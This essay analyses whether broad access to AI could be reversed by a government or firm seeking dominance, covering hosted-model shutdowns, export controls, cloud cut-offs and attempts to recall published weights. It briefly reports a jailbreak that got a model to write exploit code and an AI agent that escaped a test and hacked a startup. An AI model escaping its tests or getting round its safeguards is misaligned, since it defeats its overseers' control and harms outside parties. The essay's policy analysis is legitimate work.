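# Whether Broad Access to AI Can Be Reversed

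## What broad access consists of and what reversing it would mean

Broad access to artificial intelligence means that many independent people, firms and states can use capable AI. Such access already exists, but it is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users early that year. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Some writers expect broad access to prevent any single ruler or company from using AI to entrench itself. But anyone who gained dominance anyway would have an obvious reason to take that access away from others, and broad access offers little protection if that turns out to be easy.

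### What someone needs in order to use AI

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In training, a developer sets the weights by feeding the network examples and adjusting them when it makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the computation that produces an answer when someone puts a question to the finished model. A training effort that cost hundreds of millions of dollars therefore produces a file that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. Compute is the processing capacity that training and inference use. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time.

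Inference needs far less hardware than training, but it can still need a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five can't hold the weights, and the model needs working memory as well. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight H100s, which then cost about $200,000, not including servers. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, the chips cost about $300,000. A university or a mid-sized firm could afford that, but most households could not. Smaller models need less hardware. Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta released in August 2026, runs on a single consumer graphics card or a Mac, according to ICT Business.

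Most people never handle weights. They use hosted models, sending requests over a network to the owner's computers, which run the model and return an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because developers who publish the weights usually withhold the training code and data.) Whether access can be reversed depends largely on who has the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit it, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. These powers are useful for stopping criminals, but they are equally useful to a host with worse motives or a government pressuring the host. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the decision to publish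 weights, acknowledges that its calculations leave out the risks of sudden withdrawal and political capture under provider-controlled access.

Having the file is not enough to run a model independently, though. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability, which is whether a developer has released something, from access, which is whether a given person has the machines, money and skill to use it. Hardware costs so much up front that many users of open-weight models rent chips from a cloud company, which brings back much of the dependence that downloading removed.

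| Way of using AI | Who has the weights | Whose chips run them | When a network is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or a licensed host | The host's or its cloud supplier's | For every request |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | The user | A cloud company's | For every request |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | The user | The user's | To download the file |

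Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Many users who seem independent may therefore rely on the same few companies. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* describes the reverse, a world in which a few firms develop all the models and many independent companies host them. An actor could capture control over who builds AI, who provides it or who directs what it does without capturing the others.

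Finally, users need a supply of new models and chips. Owners can adapt a downloaded model with some extra training, but that won't keep it at the frontier. The August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and noted that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it as a leading laboratory could. They have to wait for someone else to decide to release a better one. Meta, for example, briefly kept its newest models closed before it published Muse Glimmer. Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that open releases are becoming rarer more generally, and that an oligopoly could follow. Chips also fail or become outdated, and very few owners could make replacements.

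### Who might reverse it, and how far

A consolidator is a government, coalition of states or company that has gained dominance and wants to end others' independent access to AI. Its options depend heavily on how far its authority extends.

The most familiar case is a government that dominates inside its own borders. It has police, courts and some control over the country's networks, but people abroad continue to publish models and make chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain open models by acting alone, because digital copies cross borders easily. That seems right about containment, but a government that only wants to deprive its opponents at home of AI doesn't need to contain models worldwide.

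Alternatively, two powers might agree to restrict AI together, most obviously the United States and China. American companies run leading hosted models and Chinese developers publish many of the leading open ones, so the two countries could cut off much of the supply. Other countries would keep what they already had, and each partner would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

Then there is the single actor that dominates the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one route to it: a small group uses AI to seize the leading country, and very rapid AI development gives that country extreme dominance over all the rest. A consolidator in that position would face no rival state able to shelter models, chips or users. (A company acting alone fits awkwardly into these cases. It can withdraw the models that it hosts, but it has no police to send after anyone's hardware,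 so to go further it would need a state behind it or would have to acquire the powers of one.)

Reversal means reducing broad access so far that others' AI no longer limits the consolidator. This could happen even if many copies of AI models survived. When Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible, they mean that nobody can remove the weights from circulation once they are public. The public could still lose access, because people who have the weights can't use them if they lose the chips needed to run them.

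The mildest form of reversal stops new access but lets people keep what they have. Open releases, chip sales and new accounts all end. Little changes in the first week, but the damage builds up as the models become outdated and the machines wear out.

A harsher consolidator would remove existing access by switching off hosted models, seizing or disabling chips, cutting networks, or punishing people who keep using AI. Switching off hosted models would probably be enough to cut off most current users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites findings that closed models had about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost roughly a sixth as much to deploy. If those shares are roughly right, most AI use runs through companies that can end it without access to users' computers.

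The consolidator could instead leave access in place and make it irrelevant. People could still run their models freely, but the consolidator's own AI would be so much better, or would run on so much more hardware, that nothing they did with theirs would constrain the consolidator. Stead and Hobbs give an economic version, in which a developer makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the gains. Because usage would look normal in such a world, counting users, downloads or surviving copies cannot settle whether a reversal has happened.

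### Diffusion as a counterweight

Whether broad access can be reversed matters because of lock-in, a state in which one set of rulers, institutions or values becomes very hard to change. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Their worst case is a concentration of power that reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest it. The proposal is that widely spread AI would act as a counterweight, a capability held by others that limits what the dominant actor can do.

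Forethought explains most clearly why a counterweight might be necessary. Even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse orders, and this spreads power through a society. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. If that person also had sole use of the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, everyone else would have little means of resisting. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. A developer could do this entirely through hosted models, but it, or whoever controlled it, could later withdraw access.

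Publishing the weights is the more durable form of sharing, and it has powerful backers. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights sustain competition and so keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to head off American limits on open models. He considered that worry reasonable given what had happened to Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable, and the letter is mostly about markets. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in an essay that August about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He proposed "balance of power as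 the foundation of safety" (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*).

Critics doubt that such a balance is possible. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* points out that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from it, and asks why a strategy that has to exclude the most dangerous use should work for cyberattacks. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay that favours keeping the most advanced AI in fewer hands, raises what seems to be a harder objection. The AI that people receive must be strong enough to check the leading AI, yet too weak to let any one person take over by having it improve itself or design superweapons. That range is narrow, and the essay compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. It grants that spreading near-term models, such as the next generation of open ones,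 might well help.

Those are objections to spreading AI in the first place. Even if they fail, diffusion would restrain a would-be ruler only for as long as it lasted. Forethought concedes a "real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that no leader can remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will never try if they see no clear opening. This is a fair point about deterrence, and it means that widespread AI could do a lot of good before anyone consolidates power, but it is less reassuring about someone who has already done so.

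### The durability argument

The case that broad access would outlast such an actor's efforts to end it rests on four premises:

1. Published copies survive recall.
2. Enough hardware to run them stays outside the consolidator's control.
3. People can use them despite laws, surveillance and network cuts.
4. What they run still limits the consolidator.

Writers who call open release permanent usually mean that copies survive, and good evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that determined people can still find copies stored elsewhere. Microsoft concedes in its otherwise enthusiastic letter that developers cannot control weights once they are released. This does not apply to hosted models, whose weights outsiders do not have unless somebody steals or leaks them.

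The other premises need separate evidence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that differences in compute, expertise, language and licensing can keep access unequal even when the weights are free to all. Legal pressure might come without any consolidator. *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects governments to ban open models in a panic after the first serious AI-assisted attack. Whether an open model six months behind the frontier is strong enough to matter depends on how fast the leader is moving and what the people running the open model are trying to prevent.

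The argument needs all four premises, so a consolidator has to defeat only one. Someone could therefore be fairly confident of each premise but much less confident in the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each premise has a 90% chance of holding. If the premises were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If their failures never overlapped, it would be 60%. But the failures would probably tend to occur together, because a state that can track down hidden chips can probably also catch the people using them. That would raise the chance that all four hold above 66%, to at most 90%.

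"Defeat" is also a matter of degree. The survival of copies is close to all or nothing, because people can make as many more as they like from one intact file. Hardware and use can be partly lost, and the partial losses multiply. If half the chips stay out of the consolidator's reach, and the owners of a fifth of those dare to run them, a tenth of the original compute is still in independent use. The consolidator may then have won overall without completely winning the contest over either hardware or use. How much hardware is "enough" depends on what it takes to limit the consolidator, and that rises as the consolidator's own AI improves.

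Whether each premise holds also depends on the place and time. Copies on servers in Brazil don't help someone whose government has cut the country's internet cables, unless that person already has the file. Chips in third countries could keep independent AI running under a two-power agreement, but a world-dominant actor could target those chips too. The hardware premise could be true when chip sales stop and become false some years later because enough machines have failed, even if the consolidator has seized nothing.

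## Withdrawing access to models run by companies

Hosted models are the easiest form of AI to take away, because users never hold a copy. Access lasts only while the provider, and anyone who can give the provider orders, allows it. The provider can end access by no longer answering requests.

### How a provider can cut someone off

A provider can cut off one customer or all of them. It can cancel a single account, or the key that a customer's software uses to identify itself. It can also make rules about who may hold an account. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operated. Access can also depend on payment, which the provider only partly controls. If banks and card networks refuse to handle a customer's payments, a paid subscription ends even if the provider wants to continue it.

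A provider can also refuse requests from a whole country. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Many Chinese developers used OpenAI's models anyway, and in June 2024 the company told them it would block their traffic from 9 July. People can get around regional blocks by borrowing foreign accounts or routing their requests through other countries, but a business that needs reliable service can't depend on these workarounds.

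Withdrawing a model from everyone is simpler still, since the provider doesn't need to know anything about its customers.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can also cut off access, because they resell other firms' models and rent out the chips that run them. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other office services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds about 49%. The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, although neither company is based in the EU. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A cloud company could suspend a customer's access to AI in the same way.

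### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

The clearest case of withdrawal so far began on Tuesday 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. In the letter, quoted by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered foreigners living in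 the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order did not restrict American citizens' access. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for every customer worldwide. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

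The withdrawal affected customers immediately. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports the company's notice that existing Fable sessions and requests from software built on Fable would end with an error. New sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, or on the user's chosen default. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people who lost the best model could still use one that was only slightly worse. Businesses had more work to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised clients to check their tools for indirect connections to Fable, since some software adopts the latest model automatically.

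The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could write the same exploit code.

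If Anthropic's tests were right, removing Fable took very little away from attackers. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the motive was political, but the government did not have to convince anyone outside it of the official reason before the models went off. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told Congress that the letter had needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the government independently assesses the risks.

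### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of its products reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It does this through an "is informed" letter, which binds the company at once and requires no public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's action was the first known use of export controls against particular AI models.

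These powers probably do not cover the use of a hosted model. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce has classified as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown makes a similar point, citing three of the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

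The government might answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers let the rival reproduce the model's abilities, giving access may amount to giving away the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this reasoning is weak, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code but excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than finished programs.

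These doubts did little to help customers at the time. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later anyway. A consolidator that expects to lose such a case eventually could still deny its opponents access for several weeks, which may be enough during an election or a coup.

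### How access came back

Access returned in stages, and the government decided who regained it first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Partners abroad had to wait, although Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had previously gained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to change the list "at any time".

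He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) gives the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce can bring back the controls if the company falls short or if circumstances change. Anthropic also offered officials early access to its most capable new models, along with staff to help test them.

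Restoring access to only some users may be more useful to a ruler consolidating power than the full shutdown was. Switching off AI for everyone also hurts the banks, hospitals and ministries that keep the country running. Restoring it to a list of approved users avoids most of that harm and still keeps it from opponents. Commerce drew up its list for cybersecurity reasons, but it went from a universal shutdown to access by permission in only two weeks.

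### From two models to all of them

The June order was small compared with a general reversal. It affected two models from one company for less than three weeks. It didn't affect rival companies' models or downloaded weights.

Extending it to other American providers would probably not be technically difficult, because they can also stop serving a model. Formal orders might not be needed, since companies that have watched a rival lose its best product overnight have good reason to comply voluntarily. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the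 government's voluntary process for new models.

Congress may also provide a firmer legal basis for withdrawing access. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked a startup. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading laboratories to install ways of throttling, suspending or shutting down their systems. The sponsors' aim of stopping AI that has gone out of control is sensible, but the government could also use the switch on AI that was behaving well for people it disliked.

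Anthropic had to cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, which made the order much more disruptive than its text implied. The prospect of such disruption gives users some protection against bans, but that protection may not last. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and whether those users could reach restricted models. If providers start checking nationality routinely, a government will be able to cut off only the people it wants to, and a narrower ban is easier to maintain.

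The prospect of economic and political damage seems to have been the main restraint on the government in June. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, so he expected the government to want a quick settlement. Anthropic has since named government action among the risks to its revenue in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected publicly, Baran reports. Such pressure works on a government that needs investors, allies and voters. An actor that had already gained dominance would need them less, so Fable's quick return is only modest evidence about how long a consolidator's ban would last.

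### Open models on rented chips

Kahn quotes a security researcher who pointed out that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as the American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. The comparison fits open-weight models better than Fable, because encryption software spread by copying and nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable. Open-weight models therefore looked like the obvious alternative in June. Kilo, which sells access to many models, reported in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that the Chinese model MiniMax M3 had been its third most popular model on the marketplace OpenRouter since the Fable news broke.

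But most people who use a large open model don't run it themselves. Another of Kilo's suggested replacements, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, has a trillion weights, about two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Holding them in memory at one byte each takes at least thirteen H100s, which would cost about $325,000 at Solaiman and colleagues' prices.

Such users either pay a company that already runs the model or rent chips and load the weights themselves. Either way, the cloud company can close the account, and a government can order it to. The user may still have the weights and can take them to another host, which Fable's customers couldn't do. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all sold Fable, but they lost it when Anthropic disabled it. Kilo, by contrast, names three separate companies that serve M3. A consolidator who wants to withdraw an open model this way has to reach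 every host with enough chips. That is more work than sending one letter, but large data centres are few and hard to hide.

American law is less settled about rented chips than about exported ones. The Commerce Department restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but it has traditionally held that a foreigner who uses a computer remotely hasn't received an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting the department require licences for remote access to controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. The firm reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power, but Lutnick appears to assume in his letter that the department already had it. If his reasoning holds, the department could perhaps restrict foreigners' use of American cloud chips without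 the bill. Cloud companies can also choose to refuse customers under their contracts.

### Spreading the risk across providers

Users don't have to depend on one provider. If Anthropic's models become unavailable, they can switch to OpenAI or Google, and if all the American companies' models become unavailable, they can try Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or a Chinese developer. Gordon quotes a consultant who expected companies and governments to explore those alternatives after the order. Lower prices are another reason to switch. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output, against $50 for Fable. DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the frontier, a gap that many users could tolerate.

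Gordon also reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order were all Chinese. This is limited evidence that people left American models in response, because Anthropic only switched Fable off on the Friday night, and low prices had already drawn most of those users to the Chinese models.

Having alternatives helps against a company that goes bankrupt, changes its terms or decides to drop a customer. How much it helps against a consolidator depends on whether the same people can give orders to all the alternatives. A hospital might be able to switch among three providers, each with a one-in-ten chance of cutting it off in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a thousand. If all three are American, and there is a one-in-fifty chance that the American government orders a general cut-off, that risk alone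 is twenty times as large. Adding a fourth American provider would barely reduce it. Japan faced a milder version of this problem in June. Gordon reported on the 16th that Japan might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyberdefences, and within two weeks OpenAI was holding back its own new model at the American government's request.

Providers in other countries make broad access much harder to end. If the American government acted alone, they could keep serving most of the world, although it might still stop its own residents from reaching them by banning foreign models or blocking connections. If the United States and China acted together, Mistral and Cohere would remain, but it isn't obvious that they could supply everyone else or stay near the frontier. An actor that dominated the world could shut them down too.

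Europe is now debating whether to remain an alternative supplier of AI models. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), whose title means "Build, or surrender?", reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could gain greatly from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, thinks this would leave Europe's most important tools under someone else's control, and the Fable shutdown is an obvious example of that risk. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should do almost anything to secure access to American models, including giving the big American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives. If European governments come to believe that losing access would ruin them, whoever controls it can win concessions without cutting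 it off.

The market may meanwhile be reducing the diversity that the reply depends on. Huxiu also reports that one of Mistral's customers recently replaced Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight ones running on European servers, and halved its costs. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch those copies off from a developer's control panel, so the customer has gained some independence. But it will still rely on Chinese companies for the next version, and Mistral has one fewer customer helping to fund European models.

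## Whether published model weights can be recalled

A consolidator that can't switch off downloaded models could try to recall them, which means removing published or leaked weights from circulation. A recall could remove four different things. The official download is the easiest to remove, because the developer or the hosting site can delete the page in minutes. Mirrors are copies that other people have put online. A consolidator would have to look for them, but they are only useful if other people can find them too. Private copies are on people's own disks and in companies' storage, and their owners have no need to advertise them. A recall might also remove the practical ability to find a trustworthy copy. Even if a thousand disks still hold the file, someone who wants it might not be able to locate any of the owners, or might find several files with the right name and be unable to tell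 which is genuine.

### Past attempts to take models back

The clearest attempt at a recall involved LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it to approved researchers on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the full set of files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because users send pieces of a file directly to each other. Users also put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing open models.

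Meta responded with takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice alleging that one repository (a project folder) hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had duplicated the folder so often that GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories. One notice could therefore clear hundreds of repositories from GitHub, but it did not affect copies of the model on BitTorrent or people's own disks. Eleven weeks later, two American senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available to anyone in the world (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

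Deleting a model quickly doesn't seem to help much. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had already downloaded it and reuploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

Mistral didn't try to recall one of its unreleased models after an unknown user posted it on Hugging Face in late January 2024 under the name miqu. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. He left a comment under the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024).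 The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a leak but can't bring the file back.

Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its official Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. At the time, a Stanford researcher was urging developers to withdraw older models that could still produce child abuse images. By 7 September, volunteers had put up a replacement page on Hugging Face, which later listed 2.36 million downloads for it. Old links returned an error, but the model was otherwise about as available as before.

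The following year, after pressure from payment companies, a site called Civitai announced that it would ban image models made to imitate real people, which people had used to make non-consensual pornography. Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and its users copied the models before the ban took effect. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The announcement prompted the copying, so a competent consolidator would presumably give no warning.

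These failures don't show that a determined government would fail to recall a model. Meta is the only one of these companies that clearly pursued the copies, and it relied on copyright law. No government searched homes, threatened people with prison or ordered cloud companies to scan their customers' storage. Several of the copies also survived on Hugging Face because Hugging Face allowed them to. In October 2026 the hub removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after the person who altered it had advertised it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found similar models still on the site a month later. A hub ordered to remove every version of a model could remove many more of them.

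These cases also reflect a selection effect, because journalists write about popular models that survive, and probably nobody notices when the last people who have an obscure model delete it. The cases are good evidence that a private company can't use ordinary legal tools to recall a model that many people want, but weaker evidence that a state with police and a lot of time would fail too.

### How many copies there are

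No one knows how many copies of any major model exist, so researchers usually count downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models between November 2023 and March 2026, including 942 million of Alibaba's Qwen family. This count can overstate the number of copies because it includes every request to Hugging Face for a model's files. A company's automated tests, for example, might fetch the same small model every night without leaving a lasting copy. The count can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds only one download, and downloads from other hubs such as ModelScope aren't included.

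Still, popular models are downloaded so often that many copies would remain even if few downloads left a permanent one. Meta (2024) reported 1.2 million downloads of its Llama 3 models in their first week. If one in a thousand left a permanent private copy, that week produced 1,200 copies.

Derivatives, the models that people make by altering an existing one, add to the total. Developers shared more than 600 derivatives of Llama 3 in the same week. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including that of an IBM model with 146 descendants. A model adapted with extra training usually contains a full set of slightly changed weights, so it keeps most of the original's abilities and can be a good substitute for it. An adapter, which is a small file containing only the changes, does nothing without the original.

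Many other derivatives are compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely to save space. Nobody can recover the exact original from one of these, but that may not matter much. The Decoder reports that the leaked Mistral model, a compressed copy of an old model, still matched or beat the best model Mistral had openly released in most early tests. A recall that destroyed every exact copy but missed the compressed ones would have achieved very little.

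### The chance of destroying every copy

Suppose a model exists in 10,000 independent copies, and a consolidator has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, and on average ten copies would survive. To have even a 50% chance of destroying them all, the consolidator would need a success rate of about 99.993% per copy. It would also have trouble knowing when it had finished, because a search that found no more copies might have missed some that their owners had hidden well.

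The calculation assumes that each copy survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which isn't true of many copies. Suppose 20 storage companies hold all 10,000 copies, and an order to any one company has a 99.9% chance of destroying everything it holds. The chance of destroying every copy is then 0.999^20, or about 98%, because only 20 orders have to succeed.

Many mirrors of open models are on the same site and come from a few accounts. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked altered versions of open models on Hugging Face and found that other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. The company concludes that this redistribution lets models survive the removal of the original, which is true when a host removes one page at a time. But three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from the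 site along with its 936 copies. Copies also exist on Ollama, a separate registry, but losing Hugging Face would still remove thousands of files at once.

Private copies held by unconnected owners can also share a weakness, and one flaw in common server software might expose thousands of them. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig found a new version of an autonomous ransomware program that targeted trained AI models on corporate networks. Such models make good targets partly because companies may have no backups of them. A consolidator with much better hacking tools could use the same approach to erase the files instead of demanding a ransom.

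Offline disks are much harder to reach. Suppose the consolidator deletes every online copy, but 50 people each have the model on an offline disk. Even with a 90% chance of finding each disk, its chance of finding all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The model is more likely to survive on those 50 disks than on thousands of public mirrors hosted on a few companies' servers.

A consolidator could also wait for people to lose interest. If half of the remaining owners deleted a model each year to make room for something newer, 10,000 copies would shrink to about ten after a decade without any searching. Losses would probably slow down before then, because people who still have an old model after five years are likely to care about keeping it. For example, the uploader ZXC172 preserved Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* while describing it as several generations out of date. Archivists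 like this help models survive, but it would be unwise to count on every model having one.

### Why large models are less secure

Lambert and Brand found that small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, received about 75% of downloads. These models fit easily on an ordinary laptop's disk, and many people can run them. A consolidator would worry more about the largest open models, which are much less widely held.

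On Pirate Face, a site that turns open models into BitTorrent files, a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model had one seeder, meaning one participant offering the complete file, while a 91-megabyte language tool had seven. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since a 56-gigabyte Qwen model also had seven seeders and a 62-gigabyte model from another developer had one. The site promises that its models can never be taken down, but that is hard to believe of a file that depends on one participant staying online. Its files also download directly from Hugging Face, but a recall would probably remove them there first.

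Few people have a reason to download the DeepSeek model if they don't own enough memory to run it, so complete copies tend to be in the data centres of hosts and cloud companies. Storage is less of an obstacle, because the model fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about 17 hours. Large models also come in many separate files, and a copy doesn't work if one is missing.

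Pirate Face lists a compressed, 12-gigabyte version of the 56-gigabyte Qwen model. The same degree of compression would reduce the DeepSeek model to roughly 160 gigabytes. Many more people could then keep a copy, although the model might lose some of its ability.

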